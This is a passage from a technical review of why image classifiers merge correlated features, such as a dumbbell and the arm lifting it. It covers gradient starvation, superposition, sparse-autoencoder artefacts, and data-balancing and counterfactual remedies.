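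*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. The paper describes a network trained to tell dogs from cats after the researchers had brightened all the dog pictures and darkened all the cat pictures. The network learned to classify by brightness alone. Brightness predicted the label perfectly, so there were no exceptions to discourage the network from relying on it.

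Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the term precisely: one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified wide network when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. In a small example, a network separated two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary. When the team moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to pass between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

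Whether the network eventually learns the harder feature may depend on how rare the exceptions are. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained to tell whether two of its inputs differ. A third input agrees with the correct answer in all but a fraction λ of examples. The paper proves that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The network's confident answers on the examples where the third input agrees then suppress learning of the true rule.

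If λ shrinks quickly enough as the total number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third input were uninformative. If λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. This resembles condition (b), in which both features exist and the output gives the companion too much weight. The proof describes a limit, so it can't be used to predict the outcome for a single dataset with 2% exceptions. In experiments with coloured digits, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also found that networks learned colour early and that digit shape became dominant only later.

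### How networks memorise the exceptions

The exceptions still cause large weight updates in a network that relies on the arm, but those updates don't have to teach it to recognise the dumbbell. One of the ten armless dumbbells might lie on a purple mat that appears in no other photograph. If the network learns to label images containing that mat "dumbbell", its loss on that photograph falls just as it would if it had learned to recognise the dumbbell. A network that learns a detail of this kind for each exception will score 100% on the training set but still fail to recognise a dumbbell on the floor in a new photograph.

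In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing two versions of an artificial task. Each example had a true feature that always matched the label and a spurious feature that matched it 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing. They made the spurious feature 5 times as large so that the network would learn it faster. In one version, the examples contained only these two features. The network learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the true feature as it trained on the exceptions. It then classified new examples correctly whether or not the spurious feature matched the label.

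In the other version, Bayat and colleagues added random numbers to each example. These carried no information about the label but made every example unique. The network again began with the spurious feature, but this time it used the random numbers to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero although it had not learned to rely on the true feature, and it then failed on new exceptions. Since only the random numbers differed between the two versions, the opportunity to memorise can determine whether a network comes to rely on the true feature. Nearly every photograph has some unique detail that a network could use to memorise it.

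The team also proved a version of this result for linear models. Under certain conditions on the size of the dataset and the features, a model answers according to the spurious feature on almost every new example if it can memorise training examples, and according to the true feature if it can't. Training accuracy approaches 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two models apart.

The evidence from real images is less direct. Bayat and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds and estimated each training image's self-influence, which is how much the network's confidence in the image's correct label depends on having trained on it. The scores were higher for the groups in which the bird and background don't match, as one would expect if the network had memorised those images. But an image from a group of only 56 may also have a high score because the network can learn something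 general from it that it could learn from few other images.

The same network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the gap was wider, with 95.6% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. So the networks learned something about the true features, unlike the linear model in the proof.

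### How many exceptions a network needs

Marty and colleagues offer a way to estimate when the true rule becomes worth learning. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description consists of the rule itself plus whatever information is needed to correct its mistakes:

total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × average cost of correcting it

An arm rule that is right 98% of the time needs about 0.14 bits of corrections per photograph, or 141 bits for 1,000 photographs. A dumbbell rule needs no corrections, but it may take more bits to describe. If it takes 500 more than the arm rule, the arm rule has the shorter total description, corrections included, until the gym has about 3,500 photographs. If the arm rule failed 10% of the time, the dumbbell rule would have the shorter total after about 1,070. If the arm rule never failed, it would have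 the shorter total for any number of photographs, which is the identifiability problem again.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks from scratch on coloured digits, varying the amount of data and the reliability of the colours. They used the formula to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch from one cue to another. Across their configurations, the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory assumes a sudden switch between rules that each use a single cue. The theory also provides no simple way to determine the cost of recognising a real dumbbell. The team had to estimate costs by training networks on versions of the data with only one informative cue.

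More data did not always help. In some of the experiments, each image also carried one of many small watermark patterns, and a network that learned these could predict the label more accurately than from the digit alone. As the training set grew, reliance on the digit first rose and then fell, because the larger set made the watermarks worth learning. Similarly, a network trained on a larger collection from the same gym could learn subtler features of that gym.

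### Labelling each object separately

Labelling the arm and the dumbbell separately is one way to try to keep a network from merging them. Concept bottleneck models take this approach. They first predict a list of concepts chosen by people, such as the colour of a bird's bill, and then use those predictions to choose the class. Each training image is labelled yes or no for every concept, but usually nothing marks where in the image the concept appears.

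Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that a model can merge concepts even when each has its own label. They trained a model to recognise 112 attributes of birds and then erased the bill from a photograph. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and it still predicted two of these after they removed the whole head. Across the dataset, the model was less accurate on images with only one of two strongly correlated attributes than on images with both or neither.

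Heidemann and colleagues found a similar problem with German traffic signs. The numbers 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64 in the training labels. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the model's predictions for either number, but erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests the model was using the 2 as a proxy for the 1. However, its accuracy on the 1 was about the same whether or not the two numbers went together, and predictions for signs without the 2 varied widely between training runs. The researchers suspect other correlated features also played a part. They had enough images to compare only 18 of the 903 possible pairs of traffic-sign concepts.

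Synthetic scenes gave clearer results because the team could control the correlations. They generated 10,000 images, each with two to four shapes, and trained a network to report which of six kinds of shape were present. As the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball with flat faces) increased, accuracy on the torus stayed high, but accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. A test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem.

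When the torus and the icosphere always appeared together in training, the network scored 99.5% on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere in a test without the correlation. If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, a network that reports an icosphere whenever it sees a torus would score 44% on the icosphere. The measured 43.1% is therefore about what we would expect if the torus had completely replaced the icosphere. Other pairs failed differently; with the cube and the sphere, for example, accuracy fell on both shapes, to 66.1% and 78.4%.

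Some errors spread to shapes outside the correlated pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy fell to 44.0% on the cube and to 77.2% on the cylinder. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the cube and cylinder normally share features, which the network doesn't learn if it can use the torus to detect cubes. To test this, they trained a separate network for each shape. Accuracy on the cylinder recovered by 21.1 percentage points, but accuracy on the cube hardly changed. So sharing a network caused the drop on the cylinder. Because the cube did poorly even in a separate network, competition with other shapes for space in the network can't be the main cause of its errors. The next section covers that cause of merging.

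The team also tried giving more weight in the loss to images that contained only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% on the icosphere, and from 75.6% to 83.2% on a cube correlated with a cone. The method can't be used at a correlation of 1, because no images contain only one of the shapes.

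## How limited representational space merges correlated features

A network may also merge two objects because it lacks the room to represent them separately. A layer with 512 activations has 512 dimensions, so it can hold at most 512 features whose directions are all at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of this size. It may also need features for many things that aren't classes, such as arms.

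### Storing more features than dimensions

A network can get around this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a readout of any overlapping feature picks up part of it. Interference can stay small if only a few features are active at once, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

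Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x lists the values of n features, and the narrow layer h has only m dimensions:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction, b shifts the result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each feature is zero in some fraction of the examples and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

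With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active in 20% of the examples, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

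Suppose a single dimension stores an opposite pair of features, one as +1 and the other as −1, and a ReLU is applied to each readout. If only the first feature is present, the readouts are 1 and −1, and the ReLU correctly turns the −1 into 0. The same happens in reverse if only the second is present. But if both are present, they cancel, and both readouts are 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, as features become rarer, a ReLU readout can recover two of them from one dimension almost perfectly. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

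### What happens to features that occur together

A dumbbell and the arm lifting it would be a poor choice of features to represent in opposite directions, since they would cancel in nearly every photograph. Elhage and colleagues studied such cases by grouping features into sets whose members were either all active or all zero in any example, although their nonzero values varied independently. They found that networks favor the possible arrangements of these features in a particular order.

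If there are enough dimensions, the network stores correlated features at right angles. In one experiment with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and directions from different sets overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues got a similar result with seven features in two dimensions. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, while independent features ended up at arbitrary angles that varied between training runs.

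*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) offers an explanation for why overlapping features are much harder to separate when they occur together. If features A and B never occur together, a later layer only has to distinguish a strong signal (A) from a weak one (B). If they do, it has to give the same answer for a medium signal (A alone) and a strong one (A with B), while still rejecting a weak one (B alone). Superposition by itself therefore favors keeping the dumbbell and the arm separate, and sharing directions between features that rarely occur together.

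When a network can't place correlated features at right angles, it places them next to each other. In two dimensions, three pairs of correlated features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, so each feature added to its partner's readout instead of cancelling it.

When there isn't enough room even for that, the pair collapses. The network stores only the principal component of the two features a and b, which is

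(a + b)/√2

and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2. This is merging in the representation, or condition (a), because the two features now have a single direction.

Elhage and colleagues observed the collapse by training the autoencoder on three pairs of correlated features and varying how often each pair was active. The boundaries are approximate.

| Share of examples in which a pair is active | Result |
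|---|---|
| Up to 5% | No pairs collapsed |
| 5% to 15% | One pair collapsed |
| 15% to 20% | Two pairs collapsed |
| 25% to 50% | All three pairs collapsed |
| Above 50% | Closest to ordinary principal component analysis |

These collapses happened because different pairs were active at the same time more often, so overlap between them caused more error. A stronger correlation was not the cause, because with values drawn as described, the correlation between partners falls from about 0.74 when a pair is active in 5% of the examples to 0.60 at 50%. Features can therefore merge at correlations well below those in the gym photographs if the network is short of space and the features are common.

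Some apparent collapses come from problems in training rather than a shortage of space. Elhage and colleagues attributed some to training that had settled on a poor solution. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a replication with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When features were active in only 1% of the examples, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions because the network had not trained for long enough.

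### Why merging two objects costs so little

Suppose dumbbells and arms each appear in half of a set of photographs, and 99% of the photographs show either both or neither. If a and b represent dumbbells and arms, with +1 for present and −1 for absent, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Of the total variance of 2, 1.98 lies along the sum (a + b)/√2 and only 0.02 along the difference (a − b)/√2.

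Now suppose that an autoencoder without the ReLU has one direction left for the pair. If it stores the sum, it loses 0.02 out of 2, or 1% of the variance. If it stores the dumbbell and ignores the arm, it loses 50%. Storing the sum is clearly the better choice, and the network then reconstructs both features as (a + b)/2:

| Photograph | Dumbbell, arm | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
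| Neither | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Dumbbell alone | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Arm alone | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

A value of 0 is halfway between absent and present, so the network reconstructs a dumbbell on the floor as half a dumbbell and half an arm, and it reconstructs an arm with no dumbbell the same way. The entire 1% loss falls on the few photographs that show one object without the other. Later layers cannot distinguish a dumbbell alone from an arm alone, because the stored number is the same for both.

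With a second direction, the network could also store the difference, but it could use that direction for something else in the photographs instead. If presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, the difference has a variance of 0.005, about the same as an unrelated object that appears in 0.5% of the photographs. If kettlebells appear in 1%, an autoencoder that treats all features as equally important would do better to use the direction for kettlebells.

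Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whereas it rewards an autoencoder for accurate reconstruction. Classifier training therefore favors keeping the difference if that makes the labels more accurate, but in this example it could do so for at most 1% of the photographs.

A network with enough space to represent correlated concepts separately can still merge them, so a merged concept doesn't show that the network lacked space. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proves that when concepts are correlated strongly enough, a predictor for one can have a low error while using only the others.

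### When overlap helps

The 2022 experiments treat interference mainly as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this account is incomplete, because interference between correlated features can carry useful information. The readout of feature i, before the ReLU, is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's value, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. In the merged gym example, the reconstruction of the dumbbell is half the dumbbell's value plus half the arm's, so the arm supplies half of the answer. That is a help in 99% of the photographs.

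Prieto and colleagues used text to study this with realistic correlations. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each training example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, a format known as a bag of words. They trained autoencoders of the 2022 kind on about 1.6 million examples. Because the features were the words themselves, the researchers knew exactly what the network should recover.

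The results show that features with similar directions can still be recovered accurately. For example, if a third feature always equals the sum of two others, the data vary in only two independent ways, so two dimensions can store all three features without loss, even though their directions overlap. Something similar happened with the months of the year. The autoencoder arranged them in a circle, matching the way neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two months were at right angles, but a linear readout still recovered them with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

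In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the nonzero values within each pair varied independently. The six features varied in six substantial ways, too many for two dimensions to hold, so the features in each pair collapsed onto the same point. Related features can cluster and remain recoverable if a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. But Prieto and colleagues found that poorly recovered words, with an R² below 0.3, also formed clusters by meaning, apparently because the network had learned their topics but not how to identify the individual words.

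A tight bottleneck and weight decay both favour this kind of overlap. A tight bottleneck has far fewer dimensions than features. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the words formed distinct clusters by topic, and with 800 the clusters were weaker. Weight decay is a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. To keep features distinct and filter out interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features, here 10,000. If the network stores only the main shared patterns, the sum is the number of dimensions, here 200. Weight decay therefore favours storing only the shared patterns, and adding it did make the clusters reappear.

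This merging causes errors when features occur in new combinations, because the network has learned the correlations of its training data. In the three-feature example, the network reconstructs an input of (0, 0, 1) as (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). In the text data, the autoencoder reconstructed "Christmas" as 0.2 instead of 1 when no other word was present. Other words, such as "December", normally made up some of the difference, and they improved the reconstruction in 81% of the examples that contained "Christmas". "Beatles" had an R² close to zero by itself but above 0.5 in its usual contexts. The network could not reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, at all in unusual contexts.

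These failures only partly resemble missing a dumbbell on the floor. When the usual companions of "Christmas" appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most false reports. That isn't possible for the fully merged pair in the gym example, because both objects get the same value. An autoencoder like the one Prieto and colleagues trained would therefore tend to miss an object that appears without its companion more than it would falsely report an object when only the companion appears.

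Rare features seem to be affected most. As the team added dimensions, the months moved to nearly separate directions earlier than Roman numerals did, which the team suggests is because months are more frequent. If image networks behave the same way, an uncommon object would need more dimensions than a common one before its representation stopped depending on its surroundings.

### When the measuring tool does the merging

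Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features without naming them in advance. They train it on another network's activations, which it learns to express as a sum of a few dictionary entries, called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature. A latent that responds to both dumbbells and arms may mean that the network has merged the two, but the autoencoder may also have produced the mixture itself.

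Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call one form of this problem feature hedging. They created artificial activations from two features kept separate by placing them at right angles, then trained a sparse autoencoder with a single latent. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the first feature. When the second occurred only with the first, and did so 20% of the time, the latent also contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

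A single latent mixes two correlated features because recovering parts of both gives a lower reconstruction error than recovering one perfectly. A penalty on active latents can sometimes prevent this. When the second feature occurred in 20% of the examples with the first and 10% of those without it, a strong penalty prevented the mixing but a weak one did not. When the tool had a latent for each feature, it recovered both despite the correlation.

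To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained sparse autoencoder and continued training. If the existing latents had not mixed in other features, the new ones should not have changed them. They measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much larger in narrow autoencoders, but it was still above zero in the widest, which had 65,536 latents.

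A sparse autoencoder with enough latents can still mix correlated features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. They started an autoencoder from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training caused its latents to mix correlated features. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, they allowed five active latents. The resulting autoencoder mixed features but had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong one. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, though many of the latents were still correct.

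Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders allow too few active latents. The transcoder that Chen and colleagues used has the same two settings and may be vulnerable to similar errors.

A mixed latent is therefore a reason to test the original network with a linear probe or by retraining its output layer, but it does not prove that the network has merged anything.

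### How far this applies to image networks

Elhage and colleagues warn that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their autoencoder and the bag-of-words version both receive a ready-made list of features. An image network has to compute its features from pixels, and it may never learn to detect the dumbbell if the arm is easier to find, even with enough space to represent both. Theories for image models also often leave out correlation between features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), which tests its predictions on image encoders, assumes that features occur independently and leaves the effect of co-occurrence to future work.

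*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and compares how often two concepts are active together with how similar their directions are. The correlation was 0.28, so co-activation accounted for only about 8% of the variation in similarity. This suggests that concepts that occur together have slightly more similar directions, but that other factors matter far more. Even this weak link may be partly an artefact of hedging, which mixes correlated features and so makes their latents more alike.

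The same study found latents that could mislead anyone looking for merged concepts. For classes such as rabbits and cats, one of the most important latents was active everywhere in the image except on the animal. Its heat map would suggest that the model relied on the background, but the latent stopped activating when the researchers removed the animal.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the available space in image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer before the output. With ten classes of everyday images, the average overlap between the directions of two classes was 0.61 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten, on a scale where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same or opposite directions. Geometry alone would give similar figures, since ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average overlap of 0.61, and ten directions pointing as far apart as possible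 in ten dimensions have an average overlap of 0.11. A more informative result is that separately trained networks arranged the classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" closer to "dog". However, these classes are related because they look alike, rather than because they appear in the same photographs.

The team also found that a wide layer may provide less room than its size suggests. In a classifier with 384 dimensions and no added bottleneck, 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations under light weight decay. Under heavy weight decay, only six directions accounted for the same share.

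If lack of space were a major cause of merging, larger networks should do better on images that break the usual correlation. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that, under standard training, larger models did no worse on the hardest group and sometimes did better, with consistent gains on Waterbirds for pretrained models. But Sarridis and colleagues found almost no link between parameter count and worst-group accuracy in CLIP-type models. Neither result isolates the effect of space, since a larger model may also learn better features or start from better pretraining.

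A cleaner experiment would train the same image network at several widths, keep the co-occurrence of two objects fixed, and probe for each object separately. None of these studies did that. Heidemann and colleagues came closest by using a separate network for each shape, which ruled out competition for space as the main cause of the errors on the cube.

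## Correcting the training data

If every dumbbell in the training set appears with an arm, the labels can't show that the arm is optional until someone adds a picture of a dumbbell without one. This is the strongest argument for changing the data, but it applies only to methods that add new images, whether collected or generated. Methods that select or reweight existing photographs work only if the set already includes some exceptions, such as dumbbells without arms. When it does, these methods are a practical choice, because simple balancing has done nearly as well as much more elaborate training methods.

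### Collecting the missing combinations

The direct remedy is to add photographs of the exceptions, which are dumbbells on floors and racks, and arms holding other equipment. The gym set has two groups of 490 photographs and two of 10, so equalizing them would take 960 new photographs. In the earlier calculation based on Marty and colleagues' theory, the dumbbell rule gave the shorter total description only once the gym had about 3,500 photographs, 2,500 more than it started with. On the same assumptions, adding about 90 exceptions would be enough, so the groups may not need to be equal.

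Which photographs people add matters more than how many. Ten thousand photographs from the same gym would contain 200 exceptions instead of 20, but the arm would still predict the label 98% of the time. *Spuriosity Rankings*, a paper on sorting training images by how strongly they show a misleading cue, makes the same objection to just collecting larger datasets. The difficulty with targeted collection is that someone has to know that the arm is the problem, and then find or stage scenes that are naturally rare.

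### Balancing the photographs that exist

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) compares two ways of balancing groups. Subsampling randomly discards photographs once, before training, to cut every group to the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the photographs but draws from the small groups more often, so each group supplies an equal share of the training examples on average.

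| | Dumbbell with arm | Dumbbell alone | Arm with other equipment | Other equipment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Photographs left after subsampling | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Relative weight of each photograph after reweighting | 1 | 49 | 49 | 1 |

Either method makes the arm useless as a predictor. At the start of standard training, the 980 ordinary photographs pull towards using the arm and the 20 exceptions pull against it, leaving a net pull of 960 towards using it. Reweighting counts each exception 49 times, so the exceptions pull against the arm with a total of 980 and cancel out the ordinary photographs. All the photographs still pull towards using the dumbbell.

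Reweighting and subsampling have different effects later in training, when the network can memorise individual photographs. Once it has memorised an exception, that photograph has almost no effect on further training, even with a weight of 49. Idrissi and colleagues point out that in a linear model trained for long enough without regularisation (penalties or early stopping that limit memorisation), the weights on the photographs eventually have no effect. When the classes are separable, such a model settles on the boundary with the widest margin between them, which depends on which photographs are nearest to it and not on how heavily each one is weighted. Subsampling can still move the boundary because it removes photographs.

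Their experiments on deep networks, which measured worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and two text datasets, showed a similar difference. When they considered only weakly regularised networks, average accuracy on the worst group fell by 12 percentage points for reweighting and by 1.5 for subsampling. With regularisation, subsampling averaged 78.8%, close to the 80.5% of Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the worst group. Each pass through the data took about an eighth as long with subsampling as with Group DRO.

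These results depended on group labels even when training didn't use them. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy, subsampling lost 10.4 points of worst-group accuracy and reweighting lost 17.2. So someone still has to record whether an arm is in view in at least some of the photographs.

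Balancing classes instead of groups avoids the need for group labels during training, but it changes nothing when the classes are already the same size, as in the gym's 500 photographs of each. It can also reduce accuracy. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that discarding photographs to equalise the classes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The larger class there includes a small group of 184 birds on the wrong background, and only about 56 of them remain after the cut.

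Discarding data from the larger class worked well on CelebA because the only very small group belongs to the smaller class, so none of it was discarded. Reweighting the classes did badly there in long training runs, eventually doing no better than no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few photographs that the network trains on repeatedly. They proposed combining the methods by discarding part of the larger class and reweighting the remaining data. This combination beat either method alone on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

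Later work supports balancing the data but suggests that the choice of method matters more than the 2021 results implied. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, includes a review of this research that describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on the common benchmarks. The review also cites evidence that, in networks large enough to memorise their training data, subsampling the large groups can work where upweighting the small ones fails.

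### Finding the exceptions without group labels

A large dataset may contain armless dumbbells that nobody has labelled as armless. *Spuriosity Rankings* describes a way to find them with limited human effort. In an inspection much like that of Neuhaus and colleagues, people judged the five features of an adversarially trained network that contributed most to each ImageNet class. They marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, across 357 classes.

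The researchers then gave each image x in class c a score:

spuriosity(x, c) = average of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the spurious features i of class c

where rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. An otter in open water gets a high score and an otter on land gets a low one. To correct a network, the researchers retrain its output layer on the low-scoring images, which makes this partly a model change. For a new task, they don't need to repeat the adversarial training. They fit a new output layer on the existing features, which takes minutes.

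They also used the rankings to compare 89 models, and every one was less accurate on low-scoring images. The drop varied much more between classes than between models, and the same classes tended to be affected in different models. They conclude that training data matters far more than training method. The pattern fits that conclusion, but low-scoring images may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual poses, which would affect all models alike. In a few classes the models did worse when the cue was present, because the cue was more strongly associated with another class. Many of the high-scoring images in those classes had wrong labels or contained several objects.

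Other methods use the network's uncertainty to find the exceptions. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) rank images by the score for one class and select those near zero, where the network is undecided. They then group these images by their representations and use them to retrain the network, for example by adjusting only its output layer.

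In a test with simple shapes, squares usually appeared on the left. The images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and did not reveal this position bias. A sample of six images with scores near zero did reveal it, because three were other shapes on the left and some of the squares were not on the left. An image may also score near zero because it is mislabelled or blurred, so the selection needs checking.

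*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags likely exceptions by how a trained network responds to small changes in its input, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the large groups fell by one or two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but this mattered little because giving extra weight to an ordinary photograph is much less harmful than missing an exception. However, the result comes from a single training run on one dataset.

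Data pruning takes the opposite approach and removes the photographs from which the network learns the wrong rule. Researchers at North Carolina State University, who traced learned spurious correlations to a very small subset of the training data, propose deleting a small set of hard examples. In the gym, a likely example would be a photograph in which a towel hides most of the dumbbell but the arm is in plain view. The network can hardly classify such a photograph correctly without using the arm, and deleting it removes almost no information about dumbbells.

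Pruning should come before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers took networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a few examples, deleted those examples, and trained the networks for another 70 passes on the remaining data. On all three datasets, the networks depended on the pattern about as much as before. Pruning therefore probably requires training a new network from scratch. It also doesn't add images that the dataset lacks, such as dumbbells without an arm holding them.

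### Putting the object in new settings

The cutting and pasting that produced Waterbirds can also supply missing scenes. Some earlier methods cut up training images and recombined the parts, which limits them to scenery already in the dataset. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses an image generator instead. An object detector uses the class name to draw a box around the bird, and a segmentation model traces the bird's outline inside it. The generator then repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". The method makes four versions of every training image, and each keeps the original label.

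In an image of a lifted dumbbell, this procedure would paint over the arm if the dumbbell's outline stopped at the handle. Drawing that outline is harder than separating a bird from a lake, because a hand covers part of the dumbbell, and a detector or segmentation model that had also merged the two objects might include the hand.

The evidence that repainting helps by itself is weak. Yadav and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, but their full method also changes the model by training it to give similar representations to different versions of the same bird. Without that step, accuracy was 89.6%. Both versions also used Group DRO, which reached 91.6% in the same comparison without generated images.

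### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Repainting the background works only if someone already suspects the background. Counterfactual knowledge distillation instead uses the network's own mistakes to find out what it relies on. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed and tested it further. It works as follows:

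1. Train a classifier in the standard way, and train an image generator on the same kind of photographs.
2. Alter each photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, either a person or another model, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If the true class has not changed, add the altered image to the training set with the original label. If it has, discard the image.
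5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the classifier outputs "dumbbell" whenever it detects an arm. For an image of a lifted dumbbell, the smallest change that flips the output is removing the arm. The teacher still labels the edited image a dumbbell, and it goes into the training set with that label. For a kettlebell on the floor, the smallest change is adding an arm, and that image goes in as "other equipment". The classifier's mistake thus leads to new images of dumbbells without arms and other equipment with arms, the two groups that had too few examples.

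Sometimes the generator removes the arm but also replaces the dumbbell with a kettlebell, and the teacher then agrees that the class has changed. Delzer and Bender explain that such images usually belong to groups that are already large (here, other equipment without an arm), so adding them would only increase the imbalance.

It is difficult to flip a classifier's answer by changing an image in a way people can see, because the easiest way is often to add noise too faint to notice. Bender and colleagues make such noise less likely by using a generator that follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. The generator tries to change one feature at a time, and when it makes several versions of an image, it keeps later versions from repeating earlier changes.

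The quality of the generator made a large difference. On tissue images from two hospitals, where staining colour correlated with cancer, the best generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. One older generator left it unchanged, and two others lowered it. Randomly altering the tissue images with a diffusion model, without regard to the classifier's answer, also left accuracy unchanged.

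To check that the teacher's judgement mattered, the team tried a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random. On synthetic pictures of squares, this reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. The classifier improved when the teacher was a person, a set of masks marking the relevant region, or a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and it improved most with the network. Most of the other experiments used a network of that kind as the teacher. It stands in for a human expert, but anyone with the data to train it would already have a good classifier. There is therefore less evidence for human teachers than the main results suggest.

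Deciding when to stop is also a problem, because the validation photographs usually contain the same correlation as the training set. Bender and colleagues measure feedback accuracy, the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, which doesn't require group labels. As the classifier comes to rely on the dumbbell, the generator has to change the dumbbell to change the classifier's answer, so feedback accuracy rises.

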